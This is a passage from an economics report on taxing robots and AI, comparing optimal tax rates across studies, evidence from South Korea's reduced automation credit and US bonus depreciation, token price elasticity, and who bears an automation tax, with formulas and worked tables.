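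Their reason for the tax differs from Gates's, which was to replace the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay. In their model, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no shortfall to fill.

### The rates compared with existing taxes

A robot tax of 5.1 percent would be only partly new, because firms already pay some tax on equipment. Guerreiro and colleagues convert the estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues into a tax on the purchase price and get 3.8 percent before the 2017 tax law and 1.8 percent after it. The best plan therefore adds about 3.3 percentage points to existing taxes in its first decade and 0.4 in the second. In the third decade, the tax on robots should be lower than the one US firms already pay.

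The plan's highest rate, 5.1 percent of the purchase price, has the same effect as a tax of about 13 percent on the return from equipment. That is lower than the rate US firms actually paid in 2000, which Acemoglu and colleagues put at about 20 percent. A government could achieve most of the same effect by again requiring firms to spread the deduction for equipment over several years, without having to define what counts as a robot.

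The charge is also much smaller than the corrective tax for lost demand. In the worked example, where a machine costs 0.3, a 5.1 percent tax adds 0.015 per task. If the tax also covered integration costs, it would add just under 0.05 to the last task that the firm automates. The corrective tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is 0.30 for the same firm. For a job that pays $50,000 a year, the 5.1 percent tax would come to roughly $750 to $2,400, and the corrective tax to $15,000. A government that wants only to reduce inequality between workers has no reason to charge anything close to $15,000.

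### Why the promise to end the tax is hard to keep

Guerreiro and colleagues also calculate the best tax plan for a government that had started in 1988. It would have charged 9.1 percent in the first decade, 2.9 percent in the second, 0.7 percent in the third, and nothing from 2018. But in the same model, a government making a new plan in 2018 would choose 5.1 percent, because by then another generation would have settled into routine work, and supporting those workers could no longer affect what they choose to learn.

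Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that a later government would want to abandon it even if nothing unexpected had happened. Even before a government abandons the plan, if young people expect the tax and the support for routine workers to continue, they have less reason to learn non-routine skills, and there will be more routine workers to support. An expiry date in the law would help only if people believed that later legislatures would respect it.

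The tax may be easier to end if machines improve quickly. In the main calculation, robots become only about 2 percent cheaper each decade. Guerreiro and colleagues also try a faster scenario, named after Moore's law, in which robots become about 25 percent cheaper each decade. The best tax then starts slightly higher than in the main calculation, at 5.7 percent, but drops to 0.2 percent in the second decade and to zero in the third.

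The tax falls to zero while inequality is still rising sharply. In this scenario, non-routine workers earn 36 percent more than routine workers in the first decade and about five times as much in the third. But routine workers work fewer hours as their wages fall, so the government gains less by propping up those wages. Almost all young people have also moved into non-routine work, where robots make them more productive, so discouraging robots reduces output more. The government would still need to support the remaining routine workers, but through other taxes and benefits.

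Even 25 percent a decade is slow compared with the fall in AI prices. The study of AI prices described earlier estimates that the average price buyers pay falls by 17 percent a year, which would come to more than 80 percent over ten years. If AI affected wages as robots do in this model, a tax could help only very briefly, possibly for less time than it takes to pass the law and set up its administration.

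### When the lowest-paid are not the ones being replaced

In a model with only two groups of workers, routine and non-routine, raising routine wages always narrows the pay gap. Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, divides non-routine work into cognitive jobs, such as management, and manual jobs, such as cleaning and personal care. Routine workers tend to earn less than cognitive workers and more than manual workers, so a robot tax that raises routine wages narrows the gap with cognitive workers but widens the gap with manual workers.

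The tax can therefore reduce inequality at the top of the pay scale and increase it at the bottom, and theory alone cannot establish whether the government should tax or subsidise robots. In Thuemmel's calculations for the United States, a subsidy is best while robots are expensive, and a tax becomes best as they get cheaper.

An earlier draft reached a different result about timing, with the tax becoming negligible as robots get cheaper. It put the best US robot tax at 1.8 percent if people cannot change occupation and 0.86 percent if they can. The lower figure fits the argument about careers, because higher routine wages keep some people in occupations they would otherwise leave. The change between versions suggests that the direction of the policy depends on details of the model that are hard to measure, but the effect on welfare is small in both versions.

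In the published paper, most of the gain from reforming the existing tax system comes from adjusting the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. A government would therefore gain very little from the difficult work of distinguishing robots from other machines.

### Setting the tax from measured wage effects

The models so far depend on detailed assumptions about production and careers. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning instead derive the tax from a few quantities that researchers can estimate. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* summarises their results.

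Suppose the government reduces the number of robots by 1 percent and adjusts the income tax so that everyone is as well off as before. Lower-paid workers now earn relatively more, so less redistribution is needed through the income tax. Marginal rates, the tax on an extra dollar of earnings, can fall a little, so people work more. The gain to society is the tax they pay on this extra work. The loss is what the missing robots would have produced minus what they would have cost, which at the margin equals the tax on them. The best robot tax makes the gain and the loss equal.

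If people's hours depend on their after-tax wage and not on how rich they are, this gives

t = [ε_L/(1 + ε_L)] × (sum of T′ × z × g over all workers)/R

where t is the tax as a share of a robot's value, and ε_L is the percentage by which hours rise when after-tax pay rises by 1 percent. For each worker, T′ is the marginal income tax rate, z is earnings, and g is the percentage by which pay gaps around that worker's wage narrow when robots become 1 percent scarcer. R is total spending on robots.

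Suppose firms spend 50 cents on robots for every $100 of wages, everyone's marginal tax rate is 30 percent and ε_L is 0.3. If 1 percent fewer robots narrowed all pay gaps by only 0.002 percent, the best tax would be about 2.8 percent. Such a small effect on wages is enough because firms spend so little on robots that even a tiny change in pay across the whole workforce is large by comparison.

For the United States, MIT reports a best tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, given current income taxes. The same method gives a tax on trade of only 0.03 to 0.11 percent. Werning, one of the two economists behind the estimates, says their analysis could have produced a large tax and they did not know in advance what they would find.

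How much people change their working hours may matter as much as how robots affect wages. In the invented example, raising this response (ε_L) from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the tax from 1.1 to 4 percent, which is about the same proportional increase as from the bottom to the top of the published range. If people hardly change their hours, the income tax can redistribute with little loss of efficiency, and a robot tax adds little.

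The formula is attractive partly because nobody has to decide how much society should care about equality. Existing tax rates already reflect a judgement about that. Relying on those rates is also a limitation, because a reader who thinks current US taxes redistribute far too little has no reason to accept the resulting robot tax as the best one.

Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality increases, which agrees with the fast-progress scenario above. In the formula, for example, the best tax halves if firms spend twice as much on robots and a 1 percent change in the number of robots has the same effect on pay gaps as before.

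### A more progressive income tax

A direct response to greater inequality is to tax high earnings more and low earnings less. According to Bastani and colleagues' summary, *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (Kleven and Zidar, 2026) shows that labour should be taxed more progressively in response to automation. This supports Thuemmel's conclusion that the income tax should be the main tool for reducing inequality.

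A robot tax can still be useful when the income tax is more progressive. In Costinot and Werning's formula, the best robot tax is higher when marginal income tax rates are higher, because each additional hour of work is then worth more to the government. The more a government redistributes through the income tax, the more it gains if wages are less unequal to begin with. But the gain from adding the robot tax is small in every calculation that reports one.

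Those calculations assume the government already has a very good income tax. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, it can tailor taxes to a person's whole history of earnings and treat each generation differently. In an earlier version of their paper, the same economists report that a government limited to the existing form of the US income tax could reduce inequality by raising marginal rates and taxing robots, but with a substantial loss of efficiency. An ideal income tax would achieve this with a smaller loss but would be difficult to put into practice. Adding an equal payment to everyone is a simpler alternative, and with that payment in place a robot tax is worthwhile only while automation is partial.

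### The rates side by side

The table also includes the rates from the arguments about hardship, biased taxes and long-run efficiency.

| Study | Best rate | Percentage of | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues, main calculation | 5.1%, 2.2%, 0.6%, then 0 | Purchase price of robots | Decades from 2018 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, faster progress | 5.7%, 0.2%, then 0 | Purchase price of robots | Decades from 2018 |
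| Thuemmel, earlier draft | 0.86%, or 1.8% with fixed occupations | Price of robots | US economy at the time |
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% | Value of robots | With current US income taxes |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 7%, then 0 | Investment in automation | About 25 years |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 10.15% | Cost of a task | While labour and capital tax rates stay as they were in the 2010s |
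| Nakatani and Miyamoto | 0 | Value of robots, charged every year | Long run |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the taxes have different bases. A tax on the purchase price is paid once per machine, but an annual tax at the same rate is paid every year. The aims also differ, and each calculation assumes its own income tax and starting point.

### When AI replaces high earners

All the positive rates in the table are based on evidence from machines that replaced routine workers. Costinot and Werning's range has the narrowest basis, because it uses the measured effects of industrial robots on US wages. Thuemmel also studies robots as a replacement for routine labour. Guerreiro and colleagues define robots more broadly, but they rely on a pay gap that widened as machines took over routine work.

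AI may reduce wage inequality rather than increase it. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, reports that better-paid workers are more exposed to AI, depending on how people use it. Exposure can mean either that AI helps people do their jobs or that it replaces them, so this does not establish that high salaries will fall. If they do, a tax on AI would protect the pay of people who are better off than average, and the aim of reducing inequality would favour subsidising AI instead.

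In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) work out when that advice would reverse. Workers in their model are either cognitive or manual and cannot switch. Traditional capital, such as factories and machinery, raises cognitive wages relative to manual wages, and AI lowers them. In the early stage, cognitive workers earn more and the government redistributes towards manual workers. AI narrows the pay gap, which makes cognitive workers less inclined to cut their hours and collect support. The best policy is then to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital.

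Suppose an analyst earns $50 an hour and a plumber $35, and AI gradually pushes the analyst's wage down to $25, so the analyst now needs support. An analyst who works 2,000 hours earns $50,000, and the plumber could earn that in about 1,430 hours and receive the same support. If a tax on AI raised the analyst's wage to $26, the plumber would have to work about 1,490 hours to match the analyst's income. The government would have the same reason to tax AI as it had to tax the machines that replaced clerks. In this later stage, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise traditional capital and manual work.

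Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs. The formal condition in their model is that manual workers are the ones who would be tempted to take the support meant for the other group. Both descriptions require manual work to have become more attractive, but a government could not identify this point just by counting career changes. It would have to compare what people with similar training and hours earn in each kind of work, and watch for manual pay to overtake cognitive pay.

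A universal basic income would not move the turning point, because an equal payment to everyone changes neither relative wages nor the temptation to cut back on work. The paper gives no tax rate, and it assumes the effect of AI on relative wages instead of estimating it. Its main contribution is to show that reducing inequality can justify a subsidy for AI today and a tax later.

The model also has no end date for the tax. Its workers never change type and no new generation chooses a different type of work, so the tax lasts as long as AI keeps cognitive wages low. If young people responded by training for manual jobs, the tax might lose its purpose once the older cognitive workers retired, as in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues.

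Their own plan has a different problem, because it depends on non-routine work remaining secure for the next generation. It keeps a large pay gap so that 88 percent of young people will train for that work. But AI can now do much of the programming, analysis and writing that counted as non-routine. If it replaces the people who trained for these jobs, they will be the next group who cannot change occupation, and their children may have no better-paid work to move into.

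These models also concern inequality among workers. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that competing firms make robots and sell them at cost, so nobody gets rich from owning them. Growiec and colleagues include capital but don't treat its owners as a separate class. If AI mainly shifts income from workers to shareholders, the pay gap between two kinds of worker is the wrong measure of the problem. The positive tax rates calculated from that gap then don't show how heavily a government should tax automation to reduce the inequality that remains.

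## Evidence on how strongly automation responds to taxes

No country has charged firms for each task they automate, so nobody has measured the slope 1/k directly. The closest evidence comes from tax credits and depreciation rules, which change what firms pay for machines. Researchers compare firms strongly affected by a change in these policies with similar firms that were less affected.

Their estimates are percentages, which the basic model can convert into a slope. If machines become 1 percent more expensive, the saving per task falls by 0.01c. Since α = s/k, automation falls by c/s percent, which is 0.43 percent in the worked example. Call this response e. With a wage of 1, s equals 1/(1 + e), so

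1/k = α(1 + e)

In the worked example, 0.7 × 1.43 gives a slope of 1. Automation responds strongly when machines are only slightly cheaper than people, because a small price rise then removes much of the saving. To find the slope, a researcher needs both e and the share of tasks that firms have automated.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

In 2002, South Korea introduced a tax credit that lets firms subtract a percentage of the price of automation equipment from their tax bill, in addition to normal depreciation. From 2018, the government cut the credit from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, but left it at 7 percent for small firms. In the Korea Times article *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, Yoon described the plan as a first move that might slow automation, and people continued to call it a robot tax.

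Firms still received a subsidy after the cut. The subsidy covered much more than robots, including design computers, business software, automatic warehouses and equipment for making semiconductors.

The change was also small. Korean-made robots cost about $22,000 on average at the time, so the cut cost firms a one-time $440 per robot. Spread over ten years at 5 percent interest, that is less than $60 a year. The corrective tax for lost demand would be $15,000 a year for a $50,000 job, which is far too large for its effects to be estimated from the Korean reform.

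In *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, Braun (2026) and four co-authors evaluate the reform using data from 2014 to 2021. After the cut, annual robot installations in Korean industries fell by about 30 percent relative to the same industries in Japan. A second estimation method also suggests a fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Within Korea, installations fell much more in industries where the cut affected a larger share of firms.

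These comparisons may attribute too much to the credit. The same government also reduced research credits for large firms and cut a credit for safety equipment by the same two points. The corporate tax rate changed in 2018 for the most profitable companies, whose robots are included in the industry totals. According to Braun, Korean installations began to fall in 2017, when the government announced the reform. If the credit were the main cause, firms should have hurried to buy robots that year, while the old rates still applied.

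Japan is an imperfect comparison because it has used its own tax credit for productivity-enhancing equipment. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, find that Japanese firms eligible for that credit adopted more robots. This supports the direction of the Korean result, but not its size.

### What happened inside Korean firms

Braun also compares about 2,500 Korean firms, matching those that lost part of the credit with small firms of similar age, assets and staff costs in the same industry. She has no figures for their spending on automation, so she uses all investment in fixed assets. This investment fell by 2.8 percent of total assets at the affected firms, relative to the small ones.

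The fall is too large for the credit alone to explain. The average firm invested 6 percent of its assets a year, so the estimate implies that a price increase of two or three percent cut investment almost in half. Many affected firms did not use the credit. Braun cites tax records, analysed by the economists Kang, Lee and Quach, in which almost 25 percent of large firms claimed it. The government's other measures against large companies probably account for part of the fall.

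The whole decline came from the sample's younger and smaller firms, which find it harder to raise money. Their investment fell by about 5 percent of assets, while investment at older and larger firms did not measurably change.

The results for jobs are weaker. In a 2025 summary of the same research, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues reported that affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, the average increase is 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only the older and larger firms clearly added staff, by about 4 percent, but their total payroll did not measurably rise. Braun infers that these firms hired lower-paid workers in place of robots.

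Those firms' sales also rose by about 6 percent, however, so they may have needed more workers for that reason. Braun argues that the credit had encouraged firms to buy equipment that was not worth its cost, and that sales rose because firms invested more sensibly once the credit shrank. This would fit the argument that subsidies push automation too far. But because these firms' total investment hardly changed, she cannot show that better investment choices caused the higher sales.

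Kang, Lee and Quach evaluated the reform separately in 2024, mainly using the revenue limits that separate small firms from larger ones. According to Braun's summary, they found less robot adoption. At firms with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), employment rose by 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, cite their work as a sign that such a measure could create jobs cost-effectively. The employment estimate covers only firms in that revenue range, so it does not show what happened at Korea's largest manufacturers.

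### The slope implied by the Korean figures

In Braun's example, a medium-sized firm buys a $100,000 machine. The smaller credit raises the machine's cost after all tax deductions from about $75,500 to $77,500, or 2.6 percent. If this increase caused the 30 percent fall in robot installations, e would be about 11. Machines would then cost 92 percent as much as the workers they replace, and a per-unit tax of only 8 percent of the wage would stop automation.

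This calculation confuses the number of robots firms buy each year with the number they use. Suppose an industry has 100 robots, and 10 wear out each year. If it buys 7 a year instead of 10, it still has 88 after four years. Purchases have fallen by 30 percent, but the number in use has fallen by only 12 percent, which puts e at about 4.5.

With 30 percent of tasks automated, the slope would then be about 1.65, compared with 1 in the worked example. A tax of 0.1 would lower the automation rate from 30 percent to between 13 and 14 percent. This estimate probably overstates the response over those four years, since it attributes the entire fall in installations to the credit. Over a longer period, the number of robots in use could fall further as more wear out.

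Purchases have also dropped sharply outside Korea. Braun calculates that two points of credit are worth slightly more to a firm than the right to deduct 40 percent of a machine's cost immediately. She cites a 2023 study by Eichfelder and co-authors, which found that removing a deduction of that size reduced investment by 17 to 20 percent.

### Cheaper equipment in the United States

Since 2001, the United States has almost continuously let firms deduct part of the cost of equipment early, a policy known as bonus depreciation. It works like a negative tax on equipment. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, give the example of a $1,000 computer that a firm would normally deduct over five years. If the firm can deduct half the price at once, its total deductions stay the same, but getting them sooner is worth $21.45.

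Curtis and colleagues follow manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011, with about 160,000 annual observations. Bonus depreciation helps most where the tax rules otherwise spread deductions over many years, so the researchers compare the third of plants in industries with the slowest deductions to the other two-thirds. On average, bonus depreciation lowered the cost of investment by about 2.5 percent.

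By 2011, the plants that benefited most had 7.8 percent more capital and 9.5 percent more employees than if they had developed like the others. Employment of production workers, the group machines might seem most likely to replace, rose by 11.5 percent. Curtis and colleagues found no rise in average pay after accounting for the younger and less educated people these plants hired.

Because employment grew more than capital, each worker had slightly less equipment. If the automation rate follows equipment per worker, the slope for equipment in general is about zero. Curtis and colleagues conclude that plants used the cheaper equipment to expand production, which required more workers. They attribute 90 percent of the increase in production jobs to this expansion.

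However, robots accounted for less than 0.3 percent of equipment investment worldwide in those years, so the result mostly concerns ordinary machinery. Robots could have replaced people without noticeably changing the average.

The plants' growth is also surprisingly large. Curtis and colleagues estimate that the policy increased the use of all inputs by 10 percent, although it lowered the cost of only one of them, by 2.5 percent. Early deductions may explain part of this growth by giving firms cash when they have trouble borrowing. The plants may also have taken customers from industries that benefited less. The employment gain also appears in data that include plants opening and closing, so it is not limited to plants that survived. But a comparison between industries cannot show how many jobs the policy added to the whole economy.

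Three of the same economists had reached a less favourable conclusion in an earlier paper, *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2019). It compares US counties from 2002 to 2012 by how many people worked in the industries that benefited most. Employment was on average 1.9 percent higher in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, at a cost to the government of $53,000 per job.

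In the more exposed counties, the extra job growth stopped after about 2005, while the amount of equipment continued to rise. By 2010, a 1 percent fall in the cost of capital relative to labour raised the ratio of capital to labour by more than 1 percent. This suggests that firms take years to reorganise work around cheaper machines, so studies of the first few years may miss much of the replacement of workers.

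The two studies cover different industries, which may explain part of the disagreement. Garrett and colleagues include services, and hotels and restaurants account for a third of employment in the industries that benefited most. The main weakness of their study is that the 2008 recession may have hit those industries differently. They find similar results when they compare counties within the same state and adjust for trends in each industry, so the recession is less likely to explain their findings, but they cannot rule it out.

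### Taxing all machines or only those that replace people

If cheaper equipment raised employment in US factories, a tax on all equipment could lower it. A better lathe lets a machinist make more parts. If a tax makes the lathe too expensive to buy, the factory makes fewer parts at a higher cost and may need fewer machinists. The tax would not move any work from machines back to people, because the lathe was not doing the machinist's job.

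A tax on machines that replace people has two opposing effects on employment. In the worked example, a tax of 0.1 raises the share of tasks that people do from 30 to 40 percent, so employment rises by a third if output stays the same. But the tax also raises the cost of a unit by about 9 percent, from 0.755 to 0.82, which can reduce sales. Employment would fall only if the firm lost more than a quarter of its sales as a result.

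The American evidence therefore gives reason for caution about broad taxes on equipment or computing, but it does not show what a tax on labour-replacing machines would do. The Korean credit was narrower than bonus depreciation but still covered much equipment that helps workers, which may be one reason cutting it did not clearly raise average employment.

Whether a machine replaces workers may depend on how a firm uses it. Braun cites Hirvonen and co-authors, who studied a Finnish technology subsidy and found that firms used the new equipment to make new kinds of products instead of replacing workers. In *Integrators*, Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026) note that several recent studies similarly find that firms that invest hire more people without changing their mix of skills.

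But firms that adopt robots can grow while total employment falls. Curtis and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, among others, in which automated firms became more productive and took business from rivals that employed more people. When comparing firms that buy robots with firms that don't, the rivals' lost jobs would then look like evidence that robots create employment.

### How demand for AI responds to its price

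AI developers usually charge businesses by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one. If the price rises by 1 percent, token use falls by slightly more than 1 percent, so total spending stays roughly the same.

Demirer and colleagues use data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and they describe their estimates as preliminary. The figure also doesn't measure how automation responds, because a firm can use fewer expensive tokens by switching to a cheaper model, shortening its instructions or limiting how long the model reasons. None of these changes lowers α, which falls only when the firm returns a task to a person.

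Suppose a clerk processes an insurance claim for $10. An AI system does it for $1 in tokens and $3 in human checking, so the insurer saves $6 by using AI. A 10 percent token tax adds 10 cents. If an equally good model costs 90 percent less, the insurer can switch and pay 11 cents for tokens, including the tax. Its spending on tokens falls by almost 90 percent, but AI still processes the claim. If the insurer had to keep the original model, the tax would have to exceed 600 percent to make the clerk cheaper.

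Price differences of that size exist. The 2026 update of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that open-source models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones, and that the price of a given level of model intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

Firms have used part of this fall in prices to buy better models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes the economists' report that the token-weighted median intelligence score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A token tax might therefore slow upgrading before it returned any work to people. If cheaper models made more mistakes, though, the extra checking could eventually make some tasks not worth automating.

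Costs may also now influence which model firms choose. Citadel Securities (2026), in a note for investors, suggests that a recent fall in an index of token spending may reflect a move to cheaper models. The index also falls when model prices drop, so this is only weak evidence that firms are switching, and it doesn't show that people have taken tasks back from AI.

A per-unit tax would leave less room for such adjustments. The insurer would owe the same amount per claim whichever model it used, and could avoid the tax only by returning the claim to a person or persuading the authorities that AI had not processed it. To predict how firms would respond, researchers would need to observe how many tasks firms return to people when the full cost of automating them rises, including the cost of checking, and they cannot learn this from token sales.

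### When a modest tax would change little

Evidence from robots that cost nearly as much as workers is a poor guide to how a tax would affect the use of cheap AI. In the basic model, a tax of τ reduces the automation rate by a fraction τ/s, where s is the saving from automation, so the same tax removes a smaller share of automation when the saving is large. The table shows the reduction for machines of different cost, with a wage of 1.

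| Machine cost per task | Saving per task | Reduction in automation with a tax of 0.05 | Reduction with a tax of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 17% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% | 32% |

Even if AI were nearly free, a tax of 5 percent of the wage would reduce automation by about 5 percent, provided that cost determined how much firms automated. If technology sets the limit instead, as in the corner case described earlier, a tax returns work to people only if it is larger than the saving on the hardest automated task.

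If AI does a $50,000-a-year job for $5,000, including checking, and integration costs up to $15,000 a year, the firm saves $30,000 a year at the highest integration cost. If checking the AI's work cost another $25,000 a year, the saving would fall to $5,000, and a $6,000 annual tax would be enough to make the firm bring a person back.

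## Who bears the tax within one industry

If wages stay fixed, a firm cannot pass an automation tax on to its workers, so its owners bear it unless the firm can raise prices.

If only one small firm pays the tax, perhaps because its rivals operate across a border, customers would leave if it raised its price. Its owners therefore bear the whole burden. In the worked example, a tax of 0.3 costs them 0.165 per task position.

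Owners can also bear the whole tax when it covers every large firm in a market but not the rivals that determine the price. In Banerjee and Wang's model of local services, each established firm competes with many small suppliers that sell a generic service produced by AI. Competition among the small suppliers keeps their price equal to the cost of the AI, and the established firm can charge more only to the extent that its service is better. The price for a given quality therefore does not depend on how many established firms replace their teams, so a tax on replacing those teams would not change it. A tax on every job done by AI, however, would raise the small suppliers' costs and therefore the market price.

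### When every firm pays

If all firms pay the tax and new ones can enter freely, the price has to cover the cost of production, including a normal return for owners. In the worked example, the tax adds 0.165 to the cost of a unit, and the price eventually rises by 22 percent, which covers the full increase.

The tax raises prices soonest if it rises with output, as with a charge on each insurance claim that AI processes. A yearly charge on each automated position costs the same however many claims the firm handles, so owners bear it at first. Prices rise once some firms close or stop expanding, which reduces supply.

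For a small increase in the cost of each unit, the textbook formula for a competitive market is

pass-through = ε_S/(ε_S + ε_D)

where ε_S is the percentage by which firms increase output when the price rises by 1 percent, and ε_D is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If ε_S = 3 and ε_D = 1, buyers bear three-quarters of the increase. Free entry makes ε_S very large in the long run, which brings pass-through close to 100 percent.

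With only a few firms, each one knows that its own output affects the price. If N identical firms choose how much to produce, and each additional unit costs them the same, the formula becomes

pass-through = N/(N + 1 − b)

where b describes the curvature of demand. It is zero if demand is a straight line. If a 1 percent price rise always reduces purchases by the same percentage, b equals 1 + 1/ε_D. The table applies these formulas to the cost increase of 0.165, assuming that the tax and the integration cost both vary with output.

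| Market | Pass-through | Price increase |
|---|---|---|
| One taxed firm among many untaxed rivals | 0 | 0 |
| Monopoly, straight-line demand | 1/2 | 0.083 |
| Two firms, straight-line demand | 2/3 | 0.110 |
| Seven firms, straight-line demand | 7/8 | 0.144 |
| Free entry | 1 | 0.165 |
| Monopoly, constant ε_D of 4 | 4/3 | 0.220 |

In the last row, the price rises by more than the cost, but the owners still lose about 45 percent of their profit because the monopolist sells so much less at the higher price. Pass-through therefore measures the effect on buyers, and owners' losses need a separate calculation. With straight-line demand, a small tax lowers a monopolist's profit by the full tax on every unit it sells, and also raises the price buyers pay by half the tax. The two burdens add up to more than the tax revenue because the monopolist was already selling too little, and the tax makes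 it sell even less.

Hötte and colleagues point out that competition also determines whether buyers receive the savings from automation, and that automation may weaken competition if a few firms capture most of its benefits. In that case, a tax would fall more on owners and less on buyers than it would in an industry with many small firms.

The company that sells the AI may also bear part of the tax. Suppose a single supplier has negligible running costs and customers like the firm in the worked example, with a wage of 1 and k = 1. Its most profitable price is 0.5 per task. If the government charges those customers 0.3 for each automated task, the supplier's most profitable price falls to 0.35, so an automated task costs the customer only 0.15 more. AI suppliers that compete closely and already sell near cost could not absorb the tax this way.

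### The seven-firm example

In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each firm produces the same amount whatever the price. Firms therefore cannot shift the tax to buyers by producing less, and the competitive formula gives a pass-through of zero. The tax still raises the price, but for a different reason. It keeps more workers in their jobs, and they spend half their pay on the industry's product.

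The table compares three uses of the revenue from the corrective tax of 0.30. As in the paper, spending from outside the industry totals 10. The seven firms together produce seven units, one per task position. Workers' income, owners' gain and retained revenue are amounts per task position.

| | No tax | Government keeps revenue | Firms receive revenue | Displaced workers receive revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
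| Automation rate | 65% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Workers' income | 0.545 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.860 |
| Owners' gain compared with no automation | 0.016 | −0.044 | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| Revenue the government retains | 0 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of a unit | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.86 |
| Units that outside buyers get | 5.88 | 5.54 | 5.54 | 5.38 |
| Units that workers get | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.62 |

When the government keeps the revenue, owners lose 0.06 per unit, because the tax takes all of the 0.105 they gain from the higher price and production costs them 0.06 more. With a full rebate, they gain 0.045 instead. They would break even with a rebate of about 57 percent of the revenue.

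Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that a rebate to firms leaves displaced workers uncompensated, and they see direct payments or retraining as the more natural use of the money. In the last column, displaced workers receive all of the money and firms keep automation at 35 percent. Workers spend half of the payments on the industry's product, so owners are only 0.0075 worse off than without the tax. Most of what owners recover comes from outside buyers, who pay 9 percent more than they would without the tax.

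Whether the government rebates the revenue to firms or keeps it also affects how many firms stay in business. Suppose it costs 0.94 per task position to enter the industry. Seven firms enter if there is no tax or if they receive the rebate, but only six enter if the government keeps the revenue. Output then falls by a seventh, and the price is about 20 percent higher than without the tax. Each remaining firm earns more than it did before, and buyers end up bearing much of the owners' initial loss.

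### When owners gain without a rebate

The paper's profit equation implies a simple condition for owners to gain even if they get none of the revenue back, although the condition is not among its propositions. If every firm automates a share α, each one's gain after tax is

owners' gain = (s − ℓ − τ)α − (k/2)α²

Raising the tax slightly costs owners α for each unit of the increase, because they pay it on every task they still automate. It also lowers the automation rate by 1/k. On the last task, a firm's own gain is zero, but automating that task takes ℓ(1 − 1/N) in sales from its rivals. Giving up the task therefore raises the combined profit of all firms by that amount. An increase in the tax helps owners only if

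ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k > α.

In the example, the left side is 0.30, less than the 0.65 share of tasks that firms automate (α), so a small unrebated tax hurts them. At the corrective rate, α is 0.35, and the left side is still smaller. A tax high enough to stop automation would also leave the owners worse off, cutting their gain from 0.016 to zero.

For a small tax starting from zero, the condition reduces to ℓ > s, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so with the same ℓ the machine must cost more than 65 percent of the wage. At a machine cost of 0.7, for instance, firms automate a quarter of their tasks and owners lose 0.044 compared with no automation. A tax of 0.25 stops automation and removes that loss, so there is no revenue to rebate. When the machine costs between 35 and 65 percent of the wage, a small unrebated tax hurts owners, but one high enough to stop automation helps them.

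In the seven-firm example, the corrective tax makes both workers and owners better off only if firms get most of the revenue back. Outside buyers lose in every version. They would need to spend an extra 0.088 per task position to buy the same goods as before, compared with the 0.21 that workers gain in income. A government might accept that exchange, particularly if the buyers are well off, but it would be harder to defend if they were poorer than the workers whose jobs the tax protects.

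The 6 percent price increase also depends on how much outside buyers spend. The tax raises the price of a unit by 0.105 regardless of their spending, but if they spent 5 instead of 10, the untaxed price would be lower and the increase would be about 11 percent.

### Which workers gain

The rise in workers' income from 0.545 to 0.755 goes entirely to people whose jobs the tax saves. At one of the seven firms, with 100 positions that each pay $50,000, the tax reduces the number of people replaced from 65 to 35. The 30 people who keep their jobs because of the tax each earn $50,000 instead of the $15,000 that a displaced worker recovers.

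Another 35 people keep their jobs with or without the tax. Their pay does not change, but they spend $25,000 a year on the industry's product and would need about $1,540 more to buy the same amount. The 35 people who lose their jobs either way would need about $460 more, and they gain only if the government gives them some of the revenue. In the last column of the table, each receives $15,000, which doubles their income.

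The tax could hurt workers whom AI makes more valuable, such as the engineers who integrate it into a company's systems, but the model doesn't include them as a separate group. In the example, the firm's annual spending on integration falls from about $1.06 million to $306,000. If that money pays specialists, they lose up to about $750,000 of work a year, unless they find equally well-paid projects elsewhere.

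Studies of firms that use AI suggest that such workers are numerous. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, linked a survey of Italian firms with at least 50 employees to the firms' accounts and payroll records. Firms that adopted AI employed more white-collar and fewer blue-collar workers, with no detectable change in total employment. In France, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that employment grew at firms that used AI for purposes such as computer security and shrank at firms that used it for administrative processes. A tax on both uses could protect administrative jobs at the expense of jobs in computer security.

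### What buyers and owners have gained from automation

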